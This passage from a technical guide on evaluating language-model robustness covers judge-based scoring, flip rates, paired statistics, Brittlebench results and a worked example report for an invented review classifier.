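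For multiple-choice questions, the comparison introduces both written answers and a judge to read them, so it doesn't show how much of the improvement comes from the judge. Careful pattern matching on the same written answers might have done as well.

Some figures in the paper's text don't match its tables. The text gives 0.17 as the range of Gemma 2's accuracy on ARC-Challenge when the judge scored the answers. But the table gives a standard deviation of 0.005 for those twelve scores, so they can't be more than about 0.025 apart. The intended figure may be 0.017. The text also gives the rank correlation for NarrativeQA under word-overlap scoring as 0.40, while the table gives 0.59.

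Using the judge also made scores steadier for two older models. The standard deviation of accuracy fell from 0.141 to 0.018 for Llama-2-7B and from 0.039 to 0.010 for Mistral-7B. Newer models' ability to cope better with varied prompts therefore does not fully explain the steadier scores.

### Stable averages, unstable answers

Even when people marked the answers, the model got 27% of questions across all six benchmarks right with some templates and wrong with others. On GPQA, the figure was 48%.

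This is compatible with a very small standard deviation. Suppose a test has 1,000 questions, and the model answers 140 of them right or wrong at random in each template. The standard deviation of its accuracy is then

$$\frac{\sqrt{140 \times 0.25}}{1000} \approx 0.006,$$

close to the 0.005 for Gemma 2 on ARC-Challenge, where 14% of the marked questions changed. Gains and losses cancel in the average, but a person who asks one of those questions still gets an answer that depends on the template.

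Marking errors could explain some of the changes, because one error among 12 answers is enough to make a question look unstable. If 1% of the marks were wrong at random, about 11% of stable questions would look unstable. Such errors matter most for NarrativeQA, where the three markers agreed at a kappa of only 0.69. On ARC-Challenge and GPQA, kappa was 0.99 and 0.91, and Hua and colleagues used the majority mark, so most of the changes there are probably real.

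There is therefore good evidence that prompt sensitivity in average scores on these benchmarks is largely an artefact, especially where earlier studies used likelihood scoring. This conclusion doesn't hold for individual answers.

### Evidence on templates and evidence on noisy text

Hua and colleagues changed the template but not the question. Their results therefore can't show whether typos or other noise in the question still hurt performance when the scoring is sound, but other studies have tested this.

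| Source | What changed | How the study read the answer | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hua and colleagues | Template | LLM judge | Stable averages, changes on about a quarter of questions |
| Mehta | Template | Pattern matching | Large differences, mostly from unreadable replies |
| Wang and colleagues | Question text and option order | Trained classifier | Fewer changes than with likelihood scoring for most models, but still many |
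| Romanou and colleagues | Mostly question text, plus padding around the prompt | Tagged answer after free reasoning | Losses remain |

Wang and colleagues make the most direct comparison, because they apply both scoring methods to the same edits. They edited each question four times and calculated the entropy of the four answers, which is 0 if all four agree and 0.81 if one differs. With typos, Gemma-7B's average entropy was 0.60 by likelihood scoring and 0.40 by its written answers. An average of 0.40 would result if one of the four answers differed on half the questions and all four agreed on the rest. For Mistral-7B, which usually begins its reply with the letter, the two methods gave almost the same result (0.32 and 0.34). Likelihood scoring therefore exaggerated the effect of typos on some models, but typos also changed the models' written answers.

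Brittlebench also avoids likelihood scoring. Romanou and colleagues let the models reason freely, told them to put the final letter inside an answer tag, and extracted only that letter. Claude Opus 4.5's score still fell from 78.6% to 74.4% with typos. Each condition had only one run, so some of the measured instability could be ordinary variation between runs.

Part of the loss from padding may still be a scoring error. When the prompts contained solved examples, adding quotation marks at both ends lowered Llama 3.1 8B's score from 33.1% to 10.7%. Guessing would give roughly 20 to 25% on most of these benchmarks, so many of the replies probably lacked a readable tag. Padding is more like a change of template than like typos, which add noise to the question.

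### Check the judge

Hua and colleagues checked their judge against the majority marks. Kappa was 0.92 overall, but only 0.67 on NarrativeQA, where answers are short phrases that people also found harder to mark. They then replaced Gemini with GPT-4o mini as the judge on ARC-Challenge. The results barely changed for six of the models, but the measured sensitivity of Gemini 2.0 Flash itself fell by a factor of four, from a standard deviation of 0.020 to 0.005.

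Judges can also be too lenient with some kinds of answers. According to *Reassessing Extractive QA Datasets at Scale* (2025), a judge was less strict than people with answers about someone's job, because the correct answer may list several jobs while the response gives only some of them.

To see how judge errors affect a robustness figure, let a be the model's true accuracy, s the share of right answers that the judge accepts and f the share of wrong answers that it accepts. The measured accuracy is

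$$m = sa + f(1-a),$$

so a true drop in accuracy shrinks by the factor s − f. With s = 0.98 and f = 0.05, a drop from 80% to 70% looks like 9.3 points. That error is small, but it grows if the judge treats the two sets of responses differently. If the edits lead to longer replies and the judge accepts 15% of the wrong ones among them, the measured drop is only 6.3 points. A tester should therefore estimate s and f separately for each format and each type of edit.

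Judge errors distort counts of changed answers even more. A judge that is wrong at random on 2% of responses would make about 22% of stable questions seem to change at least once across 12 templates.

The wording of the judge's own prompt can also affect its judgements. In *JudgeSense*, Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026) respond to Hua and colleagues by examining how much prompt sensitivity the judge adds. They gave 25 judges the same items under two wordings of the instruction, and repeated one wording unchanged to measure ordinary variation. On yes/no questions about whether a statement is true, rewording lowered a judge's agreement with itself by an average of 5.7 points more than repetition did. For ratings of a summary's coherence from 1 to 5, this extra loss was 18.1 points, but it fell to 7.4 when they reduced the scale to high and low. No independent person checked that the two wordings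 called for the same judgement.

*Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Subasic, Levert and colleagues, 2026) tested a task closer to marking answers, in which judges score a response against a reference answer on a scale from 1 to 5. Across five wordings of the prompt, kappa averaged 0.47 and ranged from 0.20 for Qwen3-VL to 0.85 for GPT-oss-120B. In a smaller test over several models, repeating one prompt gave a kappa of 0.89. In much smaller tests, *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) found that judges preferred the same response under two wordings on only 7 or 8 of 10 questions, depending on the judge.

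These 2026 studies show that a different judge prompt might have changed the marks in Hua and colleagues' study. They don't repeat its comparison of templates, so they neither confirm nor refute its main result. They also measure a different kind of judging. Hua's judge had a reference answer and only two possible verdicts, which leaves less room for disagreement than a five-point scale. It also used one prompt per benchmark, so differences in the judge prompt's wording could not add variation between templates.

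A tester should therefore fix the judge's model, version and prompt before the test, ask for a yes/no verdict against a reference answer, and mark a sample again with a reworded prompt. If many verdicts change, combining several prompts helps. Subasic and colleagues obtained 86% of the improvement that comes from combining five prompts, at about twice the cost of one prompt.

People should also check a sample of the scores. *LogicSkills* (2026) describes a check of a language model that extracted answers from longer responses. GPT-4o examined 100 extractions and flagged five. A person then read those five and ten of the others, and found one clear error and one doubtful case, which gives an accuracy of 98 to 99%. That figure depends heavily on GPT-4o having caught the errors, because finding no clear error in ten unflagged extractions is compatible with an error rate of up to 26% among the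 rest. In a stronger check, people would read a random sample of accepted and rejected answers from every format, without knowing which format each came from.

### Report unreadable answers separately

A single accuracy figure often doesn't show how replies without a usable answer were scored. *ABCD* (2026) replaces a missing answer with a random option, so some failures count as correct. In *Probing Memes in LLMs* (2026), a judge sorts replies into correct, incorrect and not attempted, but the final score treats the last two the same. A model that becomes more cautious after an edit then appears to make more mistakes.

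It is better to record at least five outcomes: right, wrong, declined, cut off by the length limit, and unreadable. The extraction model in *xFinder* (2024), for example, can return "No valid answer". Judges' refusals and malformed outputs also need to be recorded separately. Bellibatlu and colleagues do this, and report that one Claude Sonnet judge declined 24.7% of the prompts about relevance and gave malformed output on another 22.4%.

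The invented figures below show why the distinction matters. The same model answers 100 questions in two formats.

| | Right | Wrong | Unreadable | Accuracy on all replies | Accuracy on readable replies | Possible accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Format A | 80 | 18 | 2 | 80% | 82% | 80 to 82% |
| Format B | 60 | 14 | 26 | 60% | 81% | 60 to 86% |

The model's readable answers are as accurate in format B as before, although it seems to lose 20 points. The last column shows the lowest and highest possible accuracy, which assume that all the unreadable answers were wrong or all were right. Accuracy on readable answers can mislead if the model breaks the format more often on hard questions, so someone should read the unreadable answers, or at least a random sample of them.

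A tester who uses a second method to recover answers should apply it to every reply. *From Next-Token to Mathematics* describes a procedure that re-examines only the replies marked wrong, so it can only raise a score. The paper found that few wrong answers were marked right, but a tester using different formats would have to check this again.

Some unreadable outputs are real failures. When Romanou and colleagues split words in programming tasks, models copied the stray spaces into their code and wrote lines such as `return numbe r - i nt(numbe r)`. The intended logic is correct, but the program doesn't run. A product that needs valid JSON also fails if the model adds a code fence that the product's software can't handle. For these uses, the main result should be accuracy on all replies, with the share of unreadable replies beside it to show what needs fixing.

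## Measure, compare and report robustness

After marking every reply, the tester has two lists of right and wrong answers, one for the original texts and one for the edited texts. Several measures can summarise these lists, but each omits some information.

### Five measures of the same result

Suppose the hotel classifier labels 1,000 reviews, first as written and then with typos.

| | Right with typos | Wrong with typos | Total |
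|---|---|---|---|
| Right on the original | 820 | 60 | 880 |
| Wrong on the original | 35 | 85 | 120 |
| Total | 855 | 145 | 1,000 |

The typos broke 60 answers and repaired 35.

| Measure | Calculation | Result | What it hides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy drop | 88.0 − 85.5 | 2.5 points | Breaks and repairs that cancel |
| Relative drop | 2.5 ÷ 88.0 | 2.8% | The score that guessing would reach |
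| Flip rate | (60 + 35) ÷ 1,000 | 9.5% | The direction of the changes, and how many would happen without an edit |
| Average-case score | 855 ÷ 1,000 | 85.5% | The clean score, and whether the same reviews fail each time |
| Worst-case score, both versions | 820 ÷ 1,000 | 82.0% | How much of the loss comes from having more versions |

The relative drop is meant to make models with different clean scores comparable, but it understates the loss when scores are close to the guessing level. If a model falls from 40% to 32.5% on four-option questions, its relative drop is 19%. Guessing would score 25%, so the model has lost half its advantage over guessing.

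*AgentPerturb* (2026) uses the relative drop to compare ten recent models on agent tasks. Hunyuan-3-High and Qwen3.8-Max both scored 64.0 on one clean benchmark, but Qwen3.8-Max lost almost three times as much after the edits. Each benchmark supplied only 25 tasks, so either clean score could be wrong by nearly 20 points. A clean score that is too high by chance also makes the drop look larger for every edit compared with it.

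Ratios between two drops are even less stable. Ganesh and colleagues report that typos hurt Qwen2-7B nearly nine times as much as Qwen2.5-7B, although Qwen2-7B had the highest clean accuracy of their 41 models. When the smaller drop is close to zero, changing a few answers can double or halve the ratio, so a report should give both drops in points.

Flip rates miss changes in confidence that don't change the model's answer, such as a fall in the probability of the right answer from 0.95 to 0.85. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) recommend using the Jensen–Shannon divergence when the model's probabilities are available. It measures how far two probability distributions differ, on a scale from 0 to 1. On a two-option question, the fall from 0.95 to 0.85 scores about 0.02. The researchers found that such measures detected real effects much more reliably than flip rates.

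### Compare the same items

Each review appears in both lists, so the analysis should use the pairs. With b as the share of answers that broke, r as the share repaired and n as the number of items, the standard error of the drop is

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{b + r - (b-r)^2}{n}}.$$

Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, derives this formula for comparing two models, and it applies equally to one model on two versions of a text. With b = 0.060 and r = 0.035, the standard error is 0.97 points and the 95% interval runs from 0.6 to 4.4 points. Treating the two lists as separate samples would give an interval from −0.5 to 5.5 points, and the tester might wrongly conclude that there was no evidence of a loss.

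A sign test gives a similar result. If typos had no overall effect, each of the 95 flips would be equally likely to be a break or a repair, and a split at least as uneven as 60 to 35 would occur about 1.4% of the time.

The drop and the flip rate can lead to different conclusions. In Tran's test of easily confused words, about 50 answers changed on each model. If half of those were breaks and half repairs, the interval for the drop would be about −1.2 to 1.2 points. The edit would then have had little effect on average accuracy, even though it changed about 4% of the 1,172 answers.

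Wang's results provide a rough scale for judging flip rates. For two models with similar accuracy p, the share of items that only one of them gets right is usually close to p(1 − p), which is 10.6% at 88% accuracy. Adding typos therefore changes the classifier's answers almost as often as switching to another model with similar accuracy would.

Sorting the flips by the edited word also helps. When Zhu and colleagues swapped letters or digits in mathematics problems, 77% of right answers became wrong if the edit changed a number, compared with 33% otherwise. Averaging the two groups would hide the possibility that many of the failures come from invalid items.

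### Run the unedited text again

A model can give different answers to the same text. Setting its temperature to 0, so that it always picks the most probable token, reduces this variation but doesn't remove it. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) found that accuracy varied across 12 hardware and software configurations even at this setting. *M-GATE* (2026) cites shifts of a few points between repeated runs, which are largest for reasoning models because an early difference can grow over a long chain of reasoning. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) reports that when a model samples its tokens, small numerical differences matter most for tokens with a probability between about 0.2 and 0.8.

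This randomness makes the accuracy drop less precise but doesn't bias it. However, it always raises the flip rate and lowers the worst-case score. A model with a 95% chance of answering each item correctly would get all of five identical copies right only 77% of the time. The control is to run the unedited texts again, as many times as there are edited versions, and calculate the same measures.

Subtracting the control's flip rate from the edit's flip rate gives a rough estimate of the edit's effect, but it can fail for unstable items. Suppose a model gets an item right half the time before an edit and never after it. The chance of a flip is 50% both between two clean runs and between a clean and an edited run, so the subtraction gives zero even though accuracy on the item fell from 50% to zero. Bellibatlu and colleagues run both wordings twice and do not interpret the difference when a model's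 repeated runs agree less than 90% of the time.

A test aimed at one feature of the text, such as the patient's gender, needs a second control that changes the text but not that feature. Yang and colleagues changed the gender in 919 medical questions, and 14.9% of DeepSeek-R1's answers changed. When they paraphrased one sentence instead, 14.1% changed, so the first figure is not evidence that the model is especially sensitive to gender. The method can still detect real effects, since it revealed a clear gender bias when models guessed people's occupations from their biographies.

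### Brittlebench's main results

The October 2026 version of Brittlebench is the broadest recent study of these edits. Romanou and colleagues tested two commercial and six open-weight models on six multiple-choice benchmarks (MMLU, ARC, TruthfulQA, MathQA, GPQA and LogiQA), and two of the open-weight models on programming (HumanEval) and school mathematics (GSM8K) as well. The table gives average clean accuracy on the multiple-choice sets, followed by the drop in points for each group of edits. "Added context" means a persona, an emotional phrase or an explanatory paraphrase.

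| Model | Clean | Word-level | Padding | Added context | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 78.6 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 74.0 | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Qwen3 32B | 81.5 | 7.5 | 5.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Qwen3 8B | 78.5 | 8.5 | 16.5 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Qwen3 4B | 75.7 | 9.3 | 7.2 | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 66.4 | 7.5 | 6.7 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 64.7 | 7.1 | 10.5 | 5.3 | None |
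| Llama 3.1 8B | 43.5 | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | None |

Each drop comes from the most harmful edit in its group, which differs between models. Claude's 6.5-point drop comes from runs of extra spaces, while GPT-5's 9.3-point drop comes from typos, which lower Claude's score by 4.3 points. The average drop across all six word-level edits is smaller, at 3.2 points for Claude and 5.5 for GPT-5. The other groups have only three edits each, so the word-level group has more chances to produce a large drop. "None" means all three paraphrases raised the score.

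The headline loss of about 21% is the 21.6 percentage points that Llama 3.1 8B lost when quotation marks surrounded the prompt, a relative drop of 50%. Older summaries can differ from the current version. Tran, for example, cites a maximum loss of 12%.

The GPT-5 row needs another check. GPT-5 lost at least 3.5 points under every edit except padding. Adding spaces around punctuation lowered its score by 3.7 points, but lowered no other model's score by more than 1.1. GPT-5 may be sensitive to almost any change, but a difference in set-up between its runs could also have lowered all those scores. Romanou and colleagues ran each condition once, so their data can't distinguish between these explanations.

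The intervals are wide because they come from resampling only six benchmarks. For word-level edits, they run from 4.2 to 10.1 points for Claude and from 4.1 to 17.2 for GPT-5. The table therefore supports the claim that word-level edits hurt every model, but not a ranking of the models by robustness.

One edit changed the ranking in 63% of cases, but this result covers only the six open-weight models and includes any change in their order on a benchmark, even a swap between two neighbours. One such swap gives a rank correlation of 0.94, where 1 means the same order. With no examples in the prompt, the average correlation was 0.91 for spaces around punctuation, 0.82 for typos and 0.63 for line breaks added as padding. Typos therefore typically caused a few small swaps, while padding reordered the models more. Without a repeated clean run, we don't know how often the order would have changed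 by chance.

The written-answer tasks gave less consistent results. Word-level edits lowered Qwen3 32B's HumanEval score from 37.2% to 0.9%, largely because the model copied the damaged text into its code. Padding lowered Qwen's GSM8K score from 65.1% to 20.5%, but Llama 3.3 70B's only from 53.8% to 49.2%. Added context raised Llama's score to 65.6%. Both models' clean GSM8K scores are low for school mathematics, since the smaller Qwen3.5-9B scored 84.5% in Zhu and colleagues' test. The prompt or the answer extraction may therefore have caused some of the errors.

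### Combined edits and step-by-step reasoning

Real messages often have several problems at once. Romanou and colleagues applied pairs of edits to MMLU questions and tested Qwen3 8B. The worst pair lowered accuracy by about 45%. This model's two largest losses from single edits, averaged over the six benchmarks, add up to 25 points, so the worst pair probably did more harm than its two edits would have done separately. The edits in a pair rarely cancelled each other out, and their order affected the result.

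This result comes from one model on one benchmark, and the validation study had checked the edits only one at a time. If each of two edits independently leaves 95% of texts valid, applying both leaves about 90% valid. A tester should therefore also check whether texts with both edits are valid, and confirm that both edits are still there. For example, a paraphrasing model may correct typos added in an earlier step.

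Step-by-step reasoning only slightly reduced the accuracy Claude Opus 4.5 lost under three word-level edits, from 2.79 to 2.38 points. Accuracy fell from 92.0% to 89.2% without reasoning and from 93.0% to 90.6% with it. Both losses are far below the 5.1 points Claude lost on average under the same edits in the main results. The reasoning analysis gives large benchmarks more weight and leaves out questions where the software couldn't extract an answer. Unreadable replies may therefore explain part of the 5.1-point loss.

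In Zhu and colleagues' tests, reasoning increased GPT-5.4's average loss, but the result varied by task. Adjacent-key errors lowered its score on HellaSwag by 23 points with reasoning and 6 without. On PIQA, a test of physical common sense, they lowered it by 8 points with reasoning and 16 without. Each task had only 100 questions. Together, the two studies give no reason to expect reasoning to make a model robust to typos.

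Two studies test newer models on longer tasks. *The Marathon of Scientific Reasoning* (2026) tests eight models, including GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash, on multi-turn scientific tasks. It adds one perturbation per task and runs each condition three times, whereas Brittlebench relies on single runs. In *AgentPerturb*, recent models such as Qwen3.8-Max still performed worse after the edits. Both studies' tasks and edits differ too much from Brittlebench's to show whether newer models are more robust.

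### Split the variance into difficulty and brittleness

Romanou and colleagues also calculate how much of the variation in a model's results comes from the edits rather than from some questions being harder than others. In this example, 1 is a right answer and 0 is a wrong one.

| Item | Clean | Typo | Padding | Paraphrase | Share right | Variance within the item |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 0 |
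| 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.250 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.188 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.00 | 0 |

For a set of ones and zeros with mean p, the variance is p(1 − p). Nine of the 16 answers are right, so the total variance is 0.5625 × 0.4375 = 0.246. The average variance within items is 0.109, and the remaining 0.137 comes from differences between items. The brittleness score is the within-item share:

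$$\Pi = \frac{V_{\text{within}}}{V_{\text{total}}} = \frac{0.109}{0.246} = 0.44.$$

In Brittlebench, the score was about one half for most of the open-weight models and above one quarter for the commercial ones. The score depends on which edits the tester includes, so scores from different sets of edits are not comparable.

Randomness between runs increases the within-item variance. Suppose a model always answers 80% of the items correctly and has a 50% chance of answering each of the rest correctly, regardless of wording. Over many conditions, its total variance is 0.09 and its within-item variance is 0.05, so its brittleness is 0.56 even though wording has no effect. This is why Romanou and colleagues describe the within-item part as an upper limit on the effect of the edits.

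Repeating every condition makes it possible to separate the variance into three parts: item difficulty, the effect of wording, and variation between identical runs. With only a few repeats, the estimates of the first two still include some of the variation between runs, which should be subtracted. Wang tested such a correction for comparisons between models. With five answers per question, the uncorrected estimate of the variation between questions was off by about 70%, even with 2,000 questions.

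The ratio can also be high for a model that rarely makes mistakes:

| | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|
| Right in all four conditions | 96% of items | 40% of items |
| Wrong in all four conditions | None | 40% of items |
| Mixed results | 4% of items, each wrong once | 20% of items, each wrong twice |
| Accuracy | 99% | 50% |
| Within-item variance | 0.0075 | 0.05 |
| Total variance | 0.0099 | 0.25 |
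| Brittleness | 0.76 | 0.20 |

Model Y gives unstable answers on five times as many items as Model X, but X has the higher score because it has almost no other variation. A report should therefore give accuracy and within-item variance next to the ratio.

Guessing has a similar effect, because a model that guesses on every question has no stable differences between items, so its brittleness is close to 1. Romanou and colleagues found high ratios on MMLU and GPQA, and suggest that many models have reached similar levels of competence on these benchmarks. For GPQA, whose questions are very hard, guessing is another plausible explanation.

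### Seeds, runs and sample size

A test result has at least three sources of random variation: which items the test includes, which words the edit changes, and how the model answers in a particular run. Adding items reduces all three. Repeating the edits with new random seeds reduces only the second, and repeating the model runs reduces only the third.

Repeated runs can still be worthwhile. Wang found that randomness in the answers usually adds more noise to a paired comparison of two models than the choice of questions. On HumanEval's 164 problems, two models with about 50% accuracy had to differ by 11 points for an unpaired test to detect the difference. Pairing reduced this to 8 points, and also averaging over many runs reduced it to between 2 and 4.

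If a test uses five typo versions of each of 1,000 reviews, the 5,000 results are not independent, because a hard review is likely to fail in several versions. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) gives formulas for paired and clustered standard errors that account for this. Another solution is to resample whole questions with all their versions, as *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) does for paraphrases. *evalci* (2026), which describes a Python library for these calculations, reports that ignoring clusters of related results can make the standard error less than a third of its correct size.

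The number of items needed depends on the flip rate and on the smallest drop that matters. With one clean and one edited version per item, these numbers give an 80% chance of detecting the drop at the 5% significance level:

| Flip rate | Drop of 1 point | Drop of 2 points | Drop of 4 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3,900 | 970 | 240 |
| 10% | 7,800 | 2,000 | 480 |
| 20% | 15,700 | 3,900 | 970 |

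A pilot with 200 items gives a rough flip rate for this calculation.

### Many comparisons and claims of no effect

If a tester runs 48 comparisons (eight models with six edits each) at the 5% level, about two will look significant even if no edit has any effect. When Yang and colleagues used a paraphrase control to reanalyse a study of medical questions, they found 5 significant results in 120 tests. Without a correction for multiple tests, chance alone would produce about six.

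For a few claims chosen in advance, Holm's method limits the chance of even one false alarm. It multiplies the smallest p-value by the number of tests, the next smallest by one less, and so on, stopping at the first result above 0.05. The hotel classifier's p-value of 0.014 is significant on its own, but if it were the smallest of six, Holm's method would raise it to 0.084, which is not significant. The Benjamini–Hochberg method is less strict and suits exploring many edits, because it controls the expected share of false alarms among the significant results.

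A non-significant result doesn't show that the model is robust, because the test may be too small to detect a drop. To claim robustness, the tester has to state the largest acceptable drop in advance and show that the whole interval lies below it. With a limit of 2 points, Tran's confusable-word edit would pass on average accuracy, but the hotel classifier's typo result would fail because its interval reaches 4.4. The test should also include an edit known to change the answer, to confirm that the procedure can detect an effect.

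### When to average over families

An average over families is meaningful if all the edits should leave the answer unchanged and the weights match real use. Suppose 20% of reviews contain typos like those in the test, which lower the score by 2.5 points, and 5% are in a dialect that lowers it by 4 points. The expected loss over all reviews is 0.2 × 2.5 + 0.05 × 4 = 0.7 points. This average helps the company estimate total errors, but the loss is still 4 points for guests who write in the dialect, so the report should also give the loss for each family.

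An equal-weight average can't be interpreted this way. Brittlebench reports an overall drop of 5.1 points for GPT-5, which combines a 0.8-point drop for padding with a 9.3-point drop for word-level edits and is far from both.

Averages are most misleading when they combine tests of different abilities. In Golsefid's study, o4-mini's accuracy fell from 98% on clean texts to 65% at the highest severity level. Most of the drop occurred at that level, which included questions with impossible premises. Every model failed almost all of these questions. Someone who saw only the accuracy curve might conclude that heavy noise caused the drop.

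### A completed report

This report is for an invented classifier. Its typo result is the one from the start of this section.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| System | Staff-opinion classifier 2.1, a language model with the product's fixed prompt, temperature 0 |
| Expected result | Same label after every edit; largest acceptable drop 2 points, set before the test |
| Texts | 1,080 reviews, one per guest, drawn at random from the past six months |
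| Validity | Five annotators read every edited text and removed 80 reviews in which at least one edit had changed the label or made it unclear |
| Edits | Typos in 10% of words; doubled spaces; one synonym; one free paraphrase. "Not" protected. All texts archived |
| Scoring | Exact match with "positive" or "negative"; unreadable replies (at most 0.4% in any condition) count as wrong |
| Repeats | Five runs on the unedited texts; two more seeds for typos, with drops of 2.2 and 2.9 points |
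| Other prompt formats | Typo drop between 1.8 and 3.3 points in four alternatives |
| Positive control | Deleting "not" from 100 negative reviews changed the predicted label in 93 |
| Statistics | Paired 95% intervals; sign tests with Holm's correction for four edits |

Clean accuracy on the remaining 1,000 reviews was 88.0%. The valid share refers to all 1,080.

| Condition | Valid share | Accuracy | Broke | Repaired | Drop in points (95% interval) | Flip rate |
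|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second clean run | – | 87.8% | 22 | 20 | 0.2 (−1.1 to 1.5) | 4.2% |
| Typos | 98.5% | 85.5% | 60 | 35 | 2.5 (0.6 to 4.4) | 9.5% |
| Doubled spaces | 99.6% | 87.9% | 25 | 24 | 0.1 (−1.3 to 1.5) | 4.9% |
| Synonym | 96.5% | 85.2% | 48 | 20 | 2.8 (1.2 to 4.4) | 6.8% |
| Paraphrase | 97.0% | 87.7% | 50 | 47 | 0.3 (−1.6 to 2.2) | 9.7% |

> Typos and synonyms lower accuracy (corrected p = 0.04 and 0.004), but either loss could be above or below the 2-point limit. Doubled spaces meet the limit. Paraphrases narrowly miss it, and they flip more than twice as many answers as a second clean run does. The average-case score over the four edits is 86.6%. The classifier labels the original and all four edited versions correctly for 77.4% of reviews, compared with 83.0% labeled correctly in all five runs on the unedited text. The test did not cover dialects, reviews in other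 languages or edits found by deliberate search.

In the last comparison, the worst-case score is 10.6 points below clean accuracy. The control matters because repeated runs without any edit account for 5.0 of those points.

### Signs of a weak report

Basic statistics are often missing. *EvalSafetyGap* cites a review of 445 articles about benchmarks, of which only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. A reviewer should be sceptical of a robustness report if:

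- It gives losses in "%" without saying whether they are points or relative drops.
- It reports accuracy before and after the edits, but not how many answers broke and how many were repaired.
- It presents the most harmful edit in a family as the effect of the whole family.
- It gives a flip rate or worst-case score without a repeated clean run.
- It compares conditions that cover different items, for example because it left out unreadable replies separately in each one.
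- It counts several versions of one text as independent items.
- It calls a model robust because a small test found no significant drop.
- It highlights a few significant results without saying how many comparisons the tester made.
- It gives no valid share, or checks only the texts that the model got wrong.
- It gives a single robustness score and no table from which a reader could recalculate it.
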